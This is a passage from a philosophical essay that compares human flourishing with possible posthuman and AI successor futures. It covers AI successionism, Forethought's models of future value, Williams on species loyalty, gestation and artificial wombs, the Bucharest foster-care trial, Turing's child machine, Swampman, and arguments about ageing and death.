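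The philosopher Walter Glannon objects that nobody could remain the same person for 200 years, because memories and plans don't extend that far. Bostrom replies that, by this reasoning, it would be bad for a small child to grow up, because adults don't remember being toddlers and toddlers don't plan for middle age. He adds that if people normally matured into posthumans, we would consider it a misfortune when someone failed to.

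The comparison with growing up answers Glannon well, but it is a weaker model for becoming posthuman. Children grow into a kind of life that the adults around them already live and can vouch for, while the first posthumans would have nobody to ask. Even the person in Paul's example who is deciding whether to become a vampire has friends who have already become one.

Bostrom also considers the Aristotelian objection that a plant does well by thriving as the kind of plant it is, so it would not be good for a clover to grow into a rhododendron. Perhaps people, likewise, do well by thriving as human beings. He replies that a clover has interests only in the loose sense that a clock needs winding, whereas people care about things. Needing sleep gives a woman a reason to go to bed, but no reason to remain a creature that needs sleep. And if the human good is to develop reason, as Aristotle thought,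 posthumans could develop it further.

A modern Aristotelian can accept the point about sleep but resist the point about reason, because she judges a human life as a whole, and faster reasoning does not automatically improve it. The two views may differ less than they seem to, though, since Bostrom allows that a posthuman might still be a human being.

### AI systems as successors

Bostrom's posthumans are people who have changed, while other writers would welcome AI systems that were never human. Torres (2026), who opposes both views, insists on this distinction in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*. Torres says that most of the Silicon Valley futurists who want posthumans to take over from our species expect to become posthumans themselves, and that many of them reject replacement by separate AIs.

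People who favour replacing humanity with AI are now called "AI successionists". *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Samuel, 2026) describes a symposium they held in New York in September 2025, which people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. The organiser, AI market researcher Dan Faggella, described humanity as a torch carrying the flame of consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value. He suggested that we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and feel kinds of bliss that people cannot imagine.

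Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on AI, reaches a similar position through a different argument. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called succession by AI or by augmented humans inevitable because nobody governs humanity as a whole, researchers will discover how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. From "the point of view of the universe", he said, this is a great transition from things that copy themselves to things that someone designs. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton asks people to embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, when he was asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA". He also told Patel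 that change should be voluntary.

Some of this language has spread to company heads. In October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people. According to Samuel, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for opposing that idea.

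Even if all four of Sutton's steps are true, they show only who will hold power, and even an inevitable takeover might not be good. Faggella gives a reason to think it would be, but his reason depends on AIs being conscious, and great ability alone would not show that they are. If they feel nothing, people who handed the world to them would be replacing conscious beings with unconscious ones while believing they were spreading consciousness. The AIs' experiences would also have to be good. If people were wrong about any of this and died out, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

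*A case against successionism for Galaxy-brain Gavin* gives a reason for caution that does not depend on loyalty to humans. It appeals to the Lindy effect, the rule of thumb that things that have lasted a long time will probably last longer. Life on Earth has improved itself from the primordial soup to modern civilisation, whereas an AI able to destroy humanity might have improved itself only briefly, so it might be more likely to stagnate. This is weak evidence, because such an AI would start with most of what humanity had learned.

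### Flourishing as the value of the whole future

In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill uses "flourishing" to describe the future rather than a person's good life. He divides the prospects for the future into Surviving, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe such as extinction this century, and Flourishing, how good the future will be if we avoid one. He multiplies the two to get the expected value of the future.

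If the chance of survival is 80% and the future, given survival, will be 10% as good as the best that people could achieve, the expected value is 8% of the best. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making the future as good as possible, without reducing the risk, would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Even an improvement in Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all the risk. These figures are close to MacAskill's own views. He concedes that improving the distant future may be harder than preventing catastrophes, so he claims only that the two have roughly similar priority.

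He thinks we have almost no idea what the best future would be like, so he proposes a nearer goal rather than a blueprint. He calls it "viatopia", a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely, many moral views can thrive, and society can still guide itself towards the best outcomes.

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explain why they expect Flourishing to be low. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future, and a "eutopia" if it has at least 90%. They define these percentages using gambles, so a future is worth 60% if it is exactly as good as a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. They count humanity's dying out as extinction only if it leaves no "morally valuable successor", so a future without human beings could score very highly.

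Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live in peace and freedom, with abundant wealth and a restored natural world. Everyone in it could flourish by most of the accounts described so far, but they think it could still achieve less than half of what was possible. Its people might own conscious digital minds and give them much worse lives than they could have had. They might fill other planets with blissful machines when knowledge and friendship were what mattered, or the reverse. Or they might stay in one solar system when they could have filled whole galaxies with good lives. They could be content and never notice the mistake, much as many people in the past saw nothing wrong with slavery.

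### Value as a product of factors

Forethought illustrates how easily this could happen with a model in which the value of a future is the product of several independent factors. Suppose there are ten, such as happiness, freedom, variety and the treatment of digital minds, and a future reaches 90% of the best possible level on each. Its value is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35% of the best. If the factors were averaged instead, the same future would score 90%. Under the product model, a future would need about 93% on every factor to be mostly great and about 99% to be a eutopia. Failing badly on one factor is enough to lose most of the value, since a future with nine perfect factors and one at 10% is worth only 10% of the best.

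In the essay's version, each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034, while a future in the top thousandth is worth about 0.48, roughly fourteen times as much.

The model fits when each factor determines how much the others are worth. For example, the total happiness in a galaxy is the number of inhabited planets times the average number of people per planet times their average happiness. If any of these is close to zero, so is the total. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the same can be true of an individual life, since someone with good friends, money and work but severe chronic pain may be little better off than average.

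Multiplying the factors together gives misleading results when one good can make up for another. A society with little great art but unusually deep friendships has not lost all the value of its friendships. The result also depends on how finely we divide the factors. If happiness is one factor at 90%, it multiplies the total by 0.9. If we instead count joy and calm as two factors at 90% each, they multiply it by 0.81, although nothing in the world has changed.

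It is also doubtful that the factors are independent, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably make other good decisions. If all five random factors always rose and fell together, the average future would be worth about 0.17 instead of 0.03. The model is therefore a useful warning against judging a future by its most attractive features, but it cannot show how much value a particular future would lose.

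### How demanding the standard should be

Besides using the model, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask which moral views are "easygoing", meaning that many futures would count as mostly great, and which are "fussy", meaning that few would. If value is proportional to the resources people use well, almost no future is mostly great. Forethought estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

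That figure also weakens the case for replacing humanity. Someone who wants to fill the universe with blissful machines could leave human beings the whole solar system and lose almost nothing. She needs another reason to want people gone, such as a fear that they would stop the machines from spreading.

A great future looks easier to reach on views that put a ceiling on value, because a modest civilisation might come close to the ceiling. But some of these views total the good and the bad separately, with a limit on each. If one happy solar system is enough to get halfway to the upper limit, one miserable solar system may be enough to get halfway to the lower one. A civilisation with good lives around 10²² stars and misery around just one would then fail to be mostly great. A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling avoids this result. But it implies that, when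 vast amounts of good and bad cancel out, one more happy solar system could turn a future no better than extinction into a eutopia.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy. A critic could instead conclude that a measure on which one unhappy solar system spoils 10²² happy ones is a bad measure. *Eigenism* (2026) denies that doubling the number of minds always doubles the value, and gives the most weight to minds that bring something irreplaceable to an existing community. This explains why a million copies of one happy AI might add little, but it seems to undervalue happy strangers who have no connection with us.

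The essay also excludes some of the main accounts of flourishing from the start, because it considers only views that can compare any possible future or gamble with any other. Nussbaum refuses to trade one capability for another below the thresholds, and Ober and Tasioulas deny that friendship and knowledge can be measured on a common scale, so neither view can readily produce the percentages that the argument needs. Supporters of these views can accept that a wonderful future might contain a serious hidden wrong without accepting that anyone should risk a 40% chance of extinction to improve on a common-sense utopia.

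### The human prejudice

Sutton asks people to adopt the universe's point of view, but Bernard Williams denied that the universe has one. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he argued that human beings are neither important nor unimportant to the universe, since things can matter only from some creature's point of view. Human beings are important to us, and he thought that was all we need to claim when we rush to save people from a burning building because they are people.

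Critics such as the Australian philosopher Peter Singer call this preference speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams thinks the two differ, because racists who had to justify themselves invented further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, while "It's a human being" needs no such support. Singer would look instead at whether each individual has properties such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why these properties should matter if being human does not. Anyone who answers that the universe is simply better for containing them is relying on the cosmic point of view again. The same question applies to Faggella's flame.

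Williams then imagines aliens who are kind, fair and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much human independence causes trouble, so they plan to painlessly remove some of our cultural differences. They might even decide that this part of the universe would be better without us. People who accept only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree with them. Williams asks in the end, "Which side are you on?" He sees loyalty to one's species as an ethical idea that people already have.

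The question now has some practical relevance. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone building AI at a large company who expects a superintelligent AI to rule humanity permanently. The developer does not prefer this outcome but thinks it much better than everyone dying. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better possibilities.

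Other philosophers disagree sharply about Williams's argument. Jeff McMahan's reminiscence *Bernard Williams* calls the essay "a profound disappointment". *A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams against Julian Savulescu, who objects that species membership is arbitrary and that speciesism is more like racism than Williams admits. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* argues that anyone who says what makes human beings valuable has to allow that something else might have more of it. Williams avoids this problem because he doesn't base our loyalty to human beings on any such property.

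Loyalty to humanity still has limits. Williams compares it to the loyalty of Basques to their own people, and a Basque may put her community first without being free to mistreat Spaniards. In the same way, loyalty to humanity is a good reason not to hand over the world, but it does not excuse cruelty to conscious AIs. Williams also says that the only question about other animals is how we should treat them, because they cannot argue back. General AIs could argue back, so on his account they would be more like the aliens than like cattle.

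### Agar on goods valued from a human point of view

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, applies a similar idea to enhancement. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he argues that an experience or way of living can be valuable for members of one species but not another. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he accepts moderate enhancement but argues that, past a certain point, greater ability can be worth less to us. For example, a spectator who has run for a bus can imagine something of what a marathon winner goes through. She could not do this for a being that ran the distance in five minutes, so its run might mean less to her.

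In reply to a related worry, Bostrom says that someone who has learned to love Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs, and that posthumans could create a culture of their own. This shows that posthuman lives need not be empty. Agar can still say that a person deciding today whether to become posthuman would be giving up things she loves for things she cannot yet appreciate. This gives her a good reason to hesitate, but it does not show that those who have already changed live badly.

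### Scheffler's infertility thought experiment

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how far our own good depends on people who come after us. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) he borrows a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which human beings have become infertile but nobody dies early. Scheffler expects that many people would lose heart. A cancer researcher might see little point in work that would take fifty years to produce results, and even scholars and artists might care less about their work.

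Most people live with purpose although they know they will die. Scheffler concludes that the survival of strangers not yet born matters more to our sense of purpose than our own survival does. Harry Frankfurt replied that music and friendship would keep much of their value even if humanity were about to end, and Susan Wolf replied that people might still find meaning in caring for one another. Nobody has lived through such a scenario, so all three are making predictions. Scheffler seems right at least about projects whose only purpose is to help later generations.

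Those who come later may not have to be human. A mathematician could be glad that AIs will extend her proofs, but a cancer researcher's work needs human patients. Whether AIs could inherit a choir's tradition depends on whether they can love its songs, since AIs that feel nothing could only store the recordings. So Scheffler's argument gives people a reason to want successors, and for some of their projects a reason to want human ones.

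### The three test futures

Bostrom would see a missed opportunity in the supported future, because such capable AIs could perhaps have given the woman a much longer and healthier life. Forethought's standard depends mostly on things she never sees, such as whether the AIs are conscious, how they fare, and what they do with the rest of the galaxy. Williams would recognise his managing aliens in the AIs that run her society, though these AIs leave her choir and family alone. She does well by Agar's and Scheffler's standards, because her pleasures are human and her grandchildren may go on singing the songs she loves.

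The ageless future is close to what Bostrom hopes for, and the people there remember enough of their long lives to answer Glannon's objection. Bostrom considers what such people would do with their time in *Deep Utopia*, a later book. He would be less confident about the change if young people took all their enhancements at once or felt they had no choice. Agar would worry about the enhanced memory and reasoning, but a man learning his seventh profession still lives in a way that people today can understand and admire. Williams's loyalty would probably extend to him too. On a view that counts total well-being, the low birth rate could be a serious fault if it left most of the available resources unused.

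The successor future divides these writers most. Successionists would celebrate it if the AIs are conscious and live well, and Forethought would then not count it as extinction. If the AIs feel nothing, this future is worthless on Faggella's view, since no one carries the flame. Bostrom's argument that people could benefit from becoming posthuman does not support it, because nobody in this future became posthuman. Williams would say that we may care about the loss of humanity without having to prove that the universe is worse for it. But nobody forced this ending on the last human beings, and loyalty to humanity does not obviously require people to have children they do not want. If the AIs can value the projects those people left unfinished, some of those projects will outlive them.

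## Gestation, birth and childhood: what a general AI would not have lived through

The AIs of the successor future might finish what people left undone, but nobody would have carried them in a womb, given birth to them or brought them up. Pope Leo's encyclical has a paragraph on what AI lacks, and many people who haven't read it suspect that a mind with no childhood must be missing something important. They draw three different conclusions from this, each of which needs a different extra premise.

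Some conclude that a general AI cannot flourish as a human being does. This follows if gestation, birth and childhood are themselves part of human flourishing, or if human flourishing just means living a human life well, as Aristotelians hold. But an AI might still live well in some way of its own, just as a sea turtle is no worse a turtle for never meeting its mother.

Others conclude that a general AI cannot understand human flourishing well enough to judge it. Their conclusion depends on the premise that a good judge must have lived through what she judges, which is too strong. Human judges would fail this test too, since nobody remembers being in the womb or being born, and most adults remember almost nothing from before the age of three. A midwife who has never had children may also know more about birth than most mothers do. A weaker premise is more plausible. Thompson argues that people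 know their own form of life partly by living it, and a woman whose parents comforted her as a child may sense what a frightened child needs without being able to say how. An AI might still learn this from the records of millions of childhoods. People could check this by comparing its advice with that of experienced parents and teachers, although the comparison would not show who was right when they disagreed.

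A further argument concludes that a world of AIs alone would lack something of value. It assumes that gestation, birth and childhood are good in themselves and that nothing the AIs do could supply the same good. Someone could accept that AIs flourish in their own way and understand people perfectly, and still think a world without children would be poorer, as a world without music would be. That world might be better in other respects, so even this conclusion does not settle whether the successor future is worse than the present.

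### Gestation

In *Were You a Part of Your Mother?* (2019), the philosopher Elselijn Kingma tentatively defends the view that a foetus is part of its mother, as her kidneys are. Most philosophers have assumed instead that it is merely inside her, which would make birth only a change of place.

She applies four tests that biologists and philosophers use to decide where an organism ends. The foetus lies within the mother's internal environment, where her body regulates its temperature. Its metabolism depends on hers, and her heart pumps more blood to support it. It is physically continuous with her, since the placenta grows into the tissue of the womb with no membrane between them. Her immune system also tolerates it. A mammal's body starts and supports a pregnancy, which it does not do for a tapeworm, though a tapeworm might seem to pass the same four tests. The foetus has different genes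 from its mother, but a transplanted kidney also has different genes from the person who receives it and is still part of that person.

Kingma makes a good case, but she limits it to organisms rather than persons and says that no moral conclusion follows from it alone. If she is right, and if people are organisms that were once foetuses, then everyone alive began as part of someone else, and no AI did. But flourishing does not seem to depend on this. Suppose a woman of forty, with good friends and work she loves, learns that she grew in a machine. The news would surprise her, but it would not show that her life was any worse than she had thought. For the child, then, gestation in a mother looks like an enabling condition.

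Engineers can so far replace only a small part of gestation, and their work is meant for babies born at the edge of survival. *Artificial Womb Technology for Extremely Premature Neonates* (De Bie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 36% of the infants whom American doctors tried to resuscitate at 22 weeks in 2022 lived to leave hospital. Only about 6% of babies born that early survive without disability. In a device from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, a lamb floats in artificial amniotic fluid while its own heart pumps its blood through an oxygenator attached to the umbilical cord. Lambs have lived like this for up to 28 days with normal brain growth. A Japanese and Australian team tried a similar device for up to 14 days on much smaller lambs, about the size of a human foetus at 22 to 25 weeks. These lambs' lungs, livers and kidneys weighed less than normal, and one lamb in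 seven had a brain injury.

Machines that could replace a whole pregnancy are still a long way off. American regulators had not yet approved human trials of the Philadelphia device when *Location, location, location* appeared in September 2025. Scientific American's *Artificial Womb Trials in Humans Could Start Soon* reports that the Philadelphia team insists its device cannot replace a whole pregnancy. Matt Kemp, who leads the Australian work, told reporters that clinical use was at least 10 to 15 years away, according to Xinhua's *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies* (2026). He hopes to give babies perhaps three or four more weeks of growth.

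Even these early devices raise a question about what birth is. Kingma and Finn, in *Neonatal Incubator or Artificial Womb?*, point out that birth changes a baby's body as well as its location. A foetus gets oxygen through the placenta and its heart works as a single pump, whereas a newborn breathes and its heart works as a double pump. An incubator supports a newborn's body, but the lamb device keeps a foetal body going outside the mother. At a public discussion in the Netherlands, someone asked whether such babies would have two birthdays. Public Discourse (2021) objects that the device is simply neonatal care because, like an incubator, it is meant to help premature infants. That fairly explains why doctors want it, but treatments with the same goal can still do very different things to the body.

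A machine that could manage a whole pregnancy would change much more. *The path toward ectogenesis* lists the hopes for it: people who cannot carry a child could have one, the sexes could become more equal, and a woman could end a pregnancy without ending the life of the foetus. Kingma and Finn also cite writers who fear new kinds of pressure on women. Less obviously, such a machine would affect who makes decisions about the foetus. A pregnant woman has a special say over her foetus because whatever happens to it happens in her body. If a machine gestated the foetus, that reason would no longer apply, and parents, doctors or AIs would have to base their authority on something else.

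Some women would also lose an experience they value for itself. Kingma quotes the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who looked at her child and was amazed that it had once been "part of me". For such a woman, pregnancy may itself be part of a good life, even if her child would do just as well in a machine. A foetus hears and touches its mother's body, which may help its development, but work is already under way to let a foetus in a device hear a parent's heartbeat.

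### Birth as a beginning

In *The Human Condition* (1958), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt used the word "natality" for the fact that human beings come into the world as newcomers, each different from everyone who has ever lived, and so can begin things that nobody expected. She thought they do this above all when they speak and act among other people, which she called a second birth, and that they cannot control the course of what they start. In an essay on education, she argued that adults should show children the world as it is without dictating what it should become, because dictating this would take away the children's own chance to begin something new.

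Arendt valued natality because it brings newcomers into the world, and a baby grown in a machine would clearly be a newcomer, even though the term taken literally excludes anything that was never born. Whether a new AI is a newcomer depends on how its makers produce it. Unpredictable behaviour is not enough, since dice are unpredictable too. Each new AI in the successor future is a variant of existing ones, so it may start with most of their opinions, whereas a human child is not born with her parents' politics. If the successors only ever make variants of themselves, their world would lack something of value. They could avoid this by making some newcomers very unlike themselves and letting them question everything.

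The ageless future has a milder form of the same problem. Births are so rare that people could hold the same offices for centuries. The four-hundred-year-old man can start over, as he has with each new profession, but he can't see his society as a stranger would.

Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher, drew on Arendt in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) to object to parents choosing their children's genes. He distinguished what has grown from what someone has made. In his view, a person can see herself as the author of her own life, and as everyone else's equal, partly because nobody else chose her genes. A woman whose parents selected her for musical talent knows that somebody did. She can later question and revise what they taught her, but not the genes they chose, and she can never make such a choice for them. Habermas accepted genetic treatment for serious disease, because doctors can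 safely assume that the future person would agree to it.

His point about authorship is not fully convincing. A woman who got her talent by chance had no more say in her genes than one whose parents chose them, and either woman can give up the violin. His point about equality is stronger. Parents who paid for a musician may feel entitled to one, and their daughter may feel she owes it to them to become one.

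This argument does not count against machine gestation alone, since the children of the ageless future may get their genes by chance and choose their enhancements as young adults. General AIs are much more clearly made, because their developers choose which behaviour to reward, and so choose much of what a model will tend to pursue. This is true even though AI researchers sometimes say that they grow their models rather than build them, because nobody writes or fully understands the billions of numbers that training produces. If Habermas is right, the developers' influence over an AI's aims sets it apart from people more than the lack of a birth does. Developers could leave those aims more open, but anyone who has to rely on the AI has a good reason to object.

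### Childhood and care

The New Zealand philosopher Annette Baier complained that philosophers since Descartes had described the mind as if people arrived in the world fully grown. In *Postures of the Mind* (1985) she called persons "second persons", meaning that they depended on others long enough to learn from them how to be a person. A baby whom people address as "you" learns in time to say "I". MacIntyre says much the same about practical reason. Kingma counts Baier among the philosophers who think being a person depends on social facts. On that reading, an upbringing would be part of what a person is. On a more cautious reading, Baier describes how human beings become persons, and something else might become one in a different way.

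Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks human childhood is so long because it is a time for exploration. Any creature has to divide its efforts between trying new things and using what it already knows. Adults with families to feed can't risk many failures, but children can because someone else feeds them. In one experiment, Gopnik and her colleagues showed preschoolers and adults a box that switched on only when certain blocks were on it together. The children worked out this unusual rule more readily than the adults, who tended to assume that a single block switched it on.

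Gopnik treats childhood mainly as a condition that makes exploration possible, and one that programmers can imitate. They already do something similar when they let a program make more random choices early in a search than later. Her account also explains why exploration and care go together in humans, since a child whom nobody protects cannot play safely.

### The Bucharest trial

The best evidence on how early care affects children comes from Romania. In 2001 the American researchers Charles Nelson, Charles Zeanah and Nathan Fox began the only randomised trial to compare foster care with life in an institution. They recruited 136 children, about 22 months old on average, from the six institutions for young children in Bucharest. Such institutions often gave children little individual attention or emotional support. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by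 social enrichment* describes how the researchers drew names from a hat to decide which children would stay and which would move to foster families the researchers had found and trained. A further 72 children of the same age, living with their own families, served as a comparison.

*Cognitive recovery in socially deprived young children* (2007) reports that the foster children soon did much better on cognitive tests. At four and a half, their average IQ was about 81, compared with 73 for the children still under usual care. Children who had always lived with their families averaged 109, so the recovery was far from complete.

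Other differences appeared later. At twelve, the children under usual care were 7.2 times as likely as the foster children to score above the cut-off for callous and unemotional traits, according to *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, but the two groups did not differ significantly when researchers compared their full range of scores. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* found that the foster children were less irritable at sixteen. At 22, however, the foster group had a higher body mass index and larger waists than the other group. Mens, Jopling and colleagues (2026), who reported this in *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*, had expected foster care to lower the risk of heart disease and diabetes.

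The researchers did not stop anyone from leaving an institution. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age twelve, some of the children had spent 4% of their lives in an institution and others 100%. Some foster placements also broke down. These moves made the two groups more alike, so the trial probably understates how much early care matters.

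The trial is strong evidence that individual care in the first years is an enabling condition for later abilities. It does not show that care is a constitutive part of a good life, meaning a part that is good whatever it leads to, because the researchers measured what became of the children. Nor does it show that only people can provide such care, since no child in the trial was looked after by a machine. An attentive machine might even be able to provide some of it. Among the boys, the reduction in callousness seemed to depend on how caregivers responded to distress at age three and a half, and not on how warm they were.

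A study of Romanian children adopted by families in England also suggests that people can make up for some missed care. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* reports that children who had spent less than six months in an institution were largely unaffected. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* found that, among the adoptees more generally, therapy and special schooling in childhood were associated with improvement into adulthood, though this does not prove that the help caused it.

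We can test whether care is also good in itself by imagining children who die before adulthood. One girl dies at six after a happy life with parents who adored her. Another dies at six after spending most of her life in a cot that people rarely came to. Care could not prepare either girl for adulthood, yet the first plainly had the better life. A hedonist would say that her life was better only because it felt better. Most of the other accounts would add that people loved her, and that a machine that felt nothing could not have loved her, however promptly it answered her cries. Aristotle, who thought that children could not yet be happy, would have to describe the difference without calling the first girl happy.

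So care probably makes a good childhood possible and is also part of what makes it good. In the ageless future, an AI sits with each child at night. If the AI feels nothing, it can still help the child grow up well, but the parents have to provide the love, and they need to be there often enough to do so. In the successor future, nobody is ever small and loved in this way, which is a loss, although no child is neglected either.

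### A machine with a childhood

An AI need not start out with an adult mind. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested that researchers write a program like a child's mind and educate it, instead of trying to write one like an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. He proposed teaching the machine with rewards, punishments and plain instructions. He knew it could not be raised exactly like a child. It might have no legs, so nobody could send it out for coal, and other children would make fun of it at school. But he cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education can succeed whenever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

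Developers now train models in a way that Turing partly foresaw. They start with a network whose connections have random strengths, and adjust those strengths as it predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Then they train it on examples of good answers, and reward it for solving problems or for giving answers that people or other models prefer. The rewards resemble Turing's, and a model that tries many solutions to a problem explores in something like Gopnik's sense. But training is very unlike a childhood. The model takes in a library's worth of text before it can do anything useful, and nobody comforts it or keeps it safe while it learns. Afterwards developers can run thousands of copies, each with the same abilities from the start.

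Present AIs therefore lack a childhood because of how developers make them, and later ones might have something closer to one. Suppose a family raised a robot for fifteen years, and it learned from them to talk, to share and to keep its promises. Baier might have to count it as a person, and it would be much harder to claim that it couldn't understand a human upbringing. Many people would still deny that it flourished, because their main objection is their doubt that it felt anything, not the lack of a childhood.

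The American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined the reverse case of an adult with no past. In a 1987 paper, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English and goes home to write philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson thought that Swampman recognises no one, because he has never met anyone before, and means nothing by the word "house", because he did not learn it in a setting that could give it a meaning. Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts at all.

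If this is right, an AI's history could limit what it understands about human life. But language models have a relevant history that Swampman lacks. They learned "house" from the writing of people who had lived in houses, which indirectly links the word to real houses. Davidson's conclusion is also hard to accept. If Swampman broke his leg on the way home, he would presumably feel it, and within a year he would have met his friends and lived in his house.

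Swampman never had a childhood, and his old friendships are not really his, but he can make new friends, and his next thirty years could go as well as Davidson's would have. So having no childhood does not seem to prevent an adult from living well. This doesn't show that an AI could live well, because Swampman has a human brain and body and an AI has neither.

### Whether AI could be a form of life

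Foot's standard of natural goodness could apply to an AI only if the AI were alive. In The New Atlantis' *AI Will Seem to Be Alive* (2025), the moral theologian Brian Boyd argues that a future AI could be. In his introduction, *Will AI Be Alive?*, he calls it an artificial form of life "in a partial but real sense". He starts from Aristotle's idea of form, the organisation that makes matter a particular kind of thing. A haystack's form only holds it together, while the form of an oak or a horse also keeps it going, makes it grow and lets it reproduce. This is why an oak can thrive and a horse can be sick, but clay can do neither. A screwdriver or a self-driving car has only the purpose its makers gave it.

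Boyd then imagines a crew of robots on a mission to bring back an asteroid for mining. Some stay behind and use what they find there to build new colonies. A robot queen makes workers and more queens, which adapt their designs to new places. After some decades, the colonies have evolved beyond anything their programmers expected. Boyd thinks such robots might have gone from being artificial to being natural, and that a colony of them could thrive or fail as an ant colony can. Hans Jonas, who tied life to metabolism, would be less likely to agree.

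Boyd does not expect these machines to be conscious. If AI advances as its most enthusiastic forecasters predict, he thinks self-replicating machines are predictable, thriving ones probable and self-aware ones only possible. He relies partly on arguments, like those of the philosopher John Searle, that programs have no awareness of their own. He also reports that a chatbot agreed that AIs lack embodied understanding when asked to criticise a passage in which he says that AI can manipulate words but not appreciate the world. That is very weak evidence, because a model trained on what people write about AI would probably give that answer whether or not it was true.

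The successors would probably be alive by Boyd's test, since they keep their society going, make new AIs and send probes to other stars. An Aristotelian could then say that they flourish in their own way without a childhood, as a sea turtle does without a mother. But this kind of flourishing carries little moral weight by itself. Boyd says that a colony of mould can thrive too, and in *We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor Worship AI* he ranks the life of AI systems with that of an ant colony or a parasitic wasp. He wants people to look after such systems responsibly, without dominating or worshipping them. Successors that could suffer and enjoy things would have a much stronger claim to our concern, whether or not they counted as a form of life.

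## Ageing and death: whether a life without them could be as good

A general AI would have had no childhood, and it need not grow old or die. People cannot change the childhoods they had, but they might one day stop ageing too. The four-hundred-year-old man in the ageless future already has. Many people suspect that his life has lost something, even if he hasn't noticed. Some of them agree with Pope Leo that people flourish through their limits, but several philosophers have reached a similar view without relying on faith.

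### Ageing, mortality and knowing that one will die

Arguments about death often fail to distinguish between ageing, mortality and the knowledge that one will die. Ageing is decline over time. Mortality is being able to die, whatever the cause. Knowing that one will die is a belief, and it can shape a person's plans decades before they decline or die.

Ageing and death do not always occur together. The hydra, a small freshwater animal, hardly ages in good conditions, and its death rate in the laboratory stays roughly level from year to year. A fish can still eat it, though it presumably knows nothing of the danger. In Greek myth, the goddess Eos asks Zeus to make her lover Tithonus immortal but forgets to ask for youth, so he ages for ever without dying.

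| Case | Declines with time | Can die | Knows it can die |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman in the supported future | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tithonus | Yes | No | Does not apply |
| A hydra | No | Yes | No |
| The man in the ageless future | No | Yes | Yes |
| An AI with a hidden shutdown date | No | Yes | No |

The man in the ageless future will almost certainly die one day. Suppose his risk of dying is 1 in 2,000 each year, roughly that of people in their twenties in a safe country today. His chance of surviving another *n* years is (1,999/2,000)ⁿ. About 82% of people like him would live at least another 400 years, half would die within about 1,390 years, and fewer than 1% would live another 10,000. Like us, he can expect to die, but he can't predict the date to within a few centuries. So an argument against living for ever may not apply to his life.

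### Williams's dilemma

Bernard Williams, who defended loyalty to humanity, also wrote the best-known modern argument against endless life. *The Makropulos case*, published in 1973, argues that it is good that people are not immortal. Its title comes from a play by Karel Čapek in which a court physician tries out an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. By the time of the play she is 337 and has had the body of a woman of about 37 for three hundred years. She finds everything joyless, refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

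Williams thought death is bad for anyone who still has categorical desires, his term for desires that give a person a reason to stay alive. A woman who wants to finish a book or see her son grow up has such a reason. Wanting painkillers doesn't give her one, because she wants them only if she is going to be alive tomorrow. Williams claimed that anyone who lived long enough would run out of categorical desires.

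His argument is a dilemma based on two conditions that an endless life must meet to be worth wanting: the person who lives it must really be me, and it must appeal to me, given what I care about now.

If Elina's character stays the same, only so many kinds of experience can make sense to her, and over three centuries she has had them all. She can repeat them, but they no longer affect her. If her character changes so that she keeps acquiring new interests, somebody may enjoy life in two thousand years. But that person may have so little in common with Elina that she has no more reason to look forward to that life than to a stranger's.

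The second half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because people change gradually. A woman of forty may want to reach ninety, and at ninety she may want to reach a hundred and forty. She never needs a reason to want to be alive in the year 4000, only a reason to want the next stretch of life, and her character at ninety is close enough to her character at a hundred and forty to supply one. Williams asks what reason people have now to live for ever, but someone who does not age never has to answer that, because she can stop taking the elixir, as Elina did.

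### Repeatable pleasures

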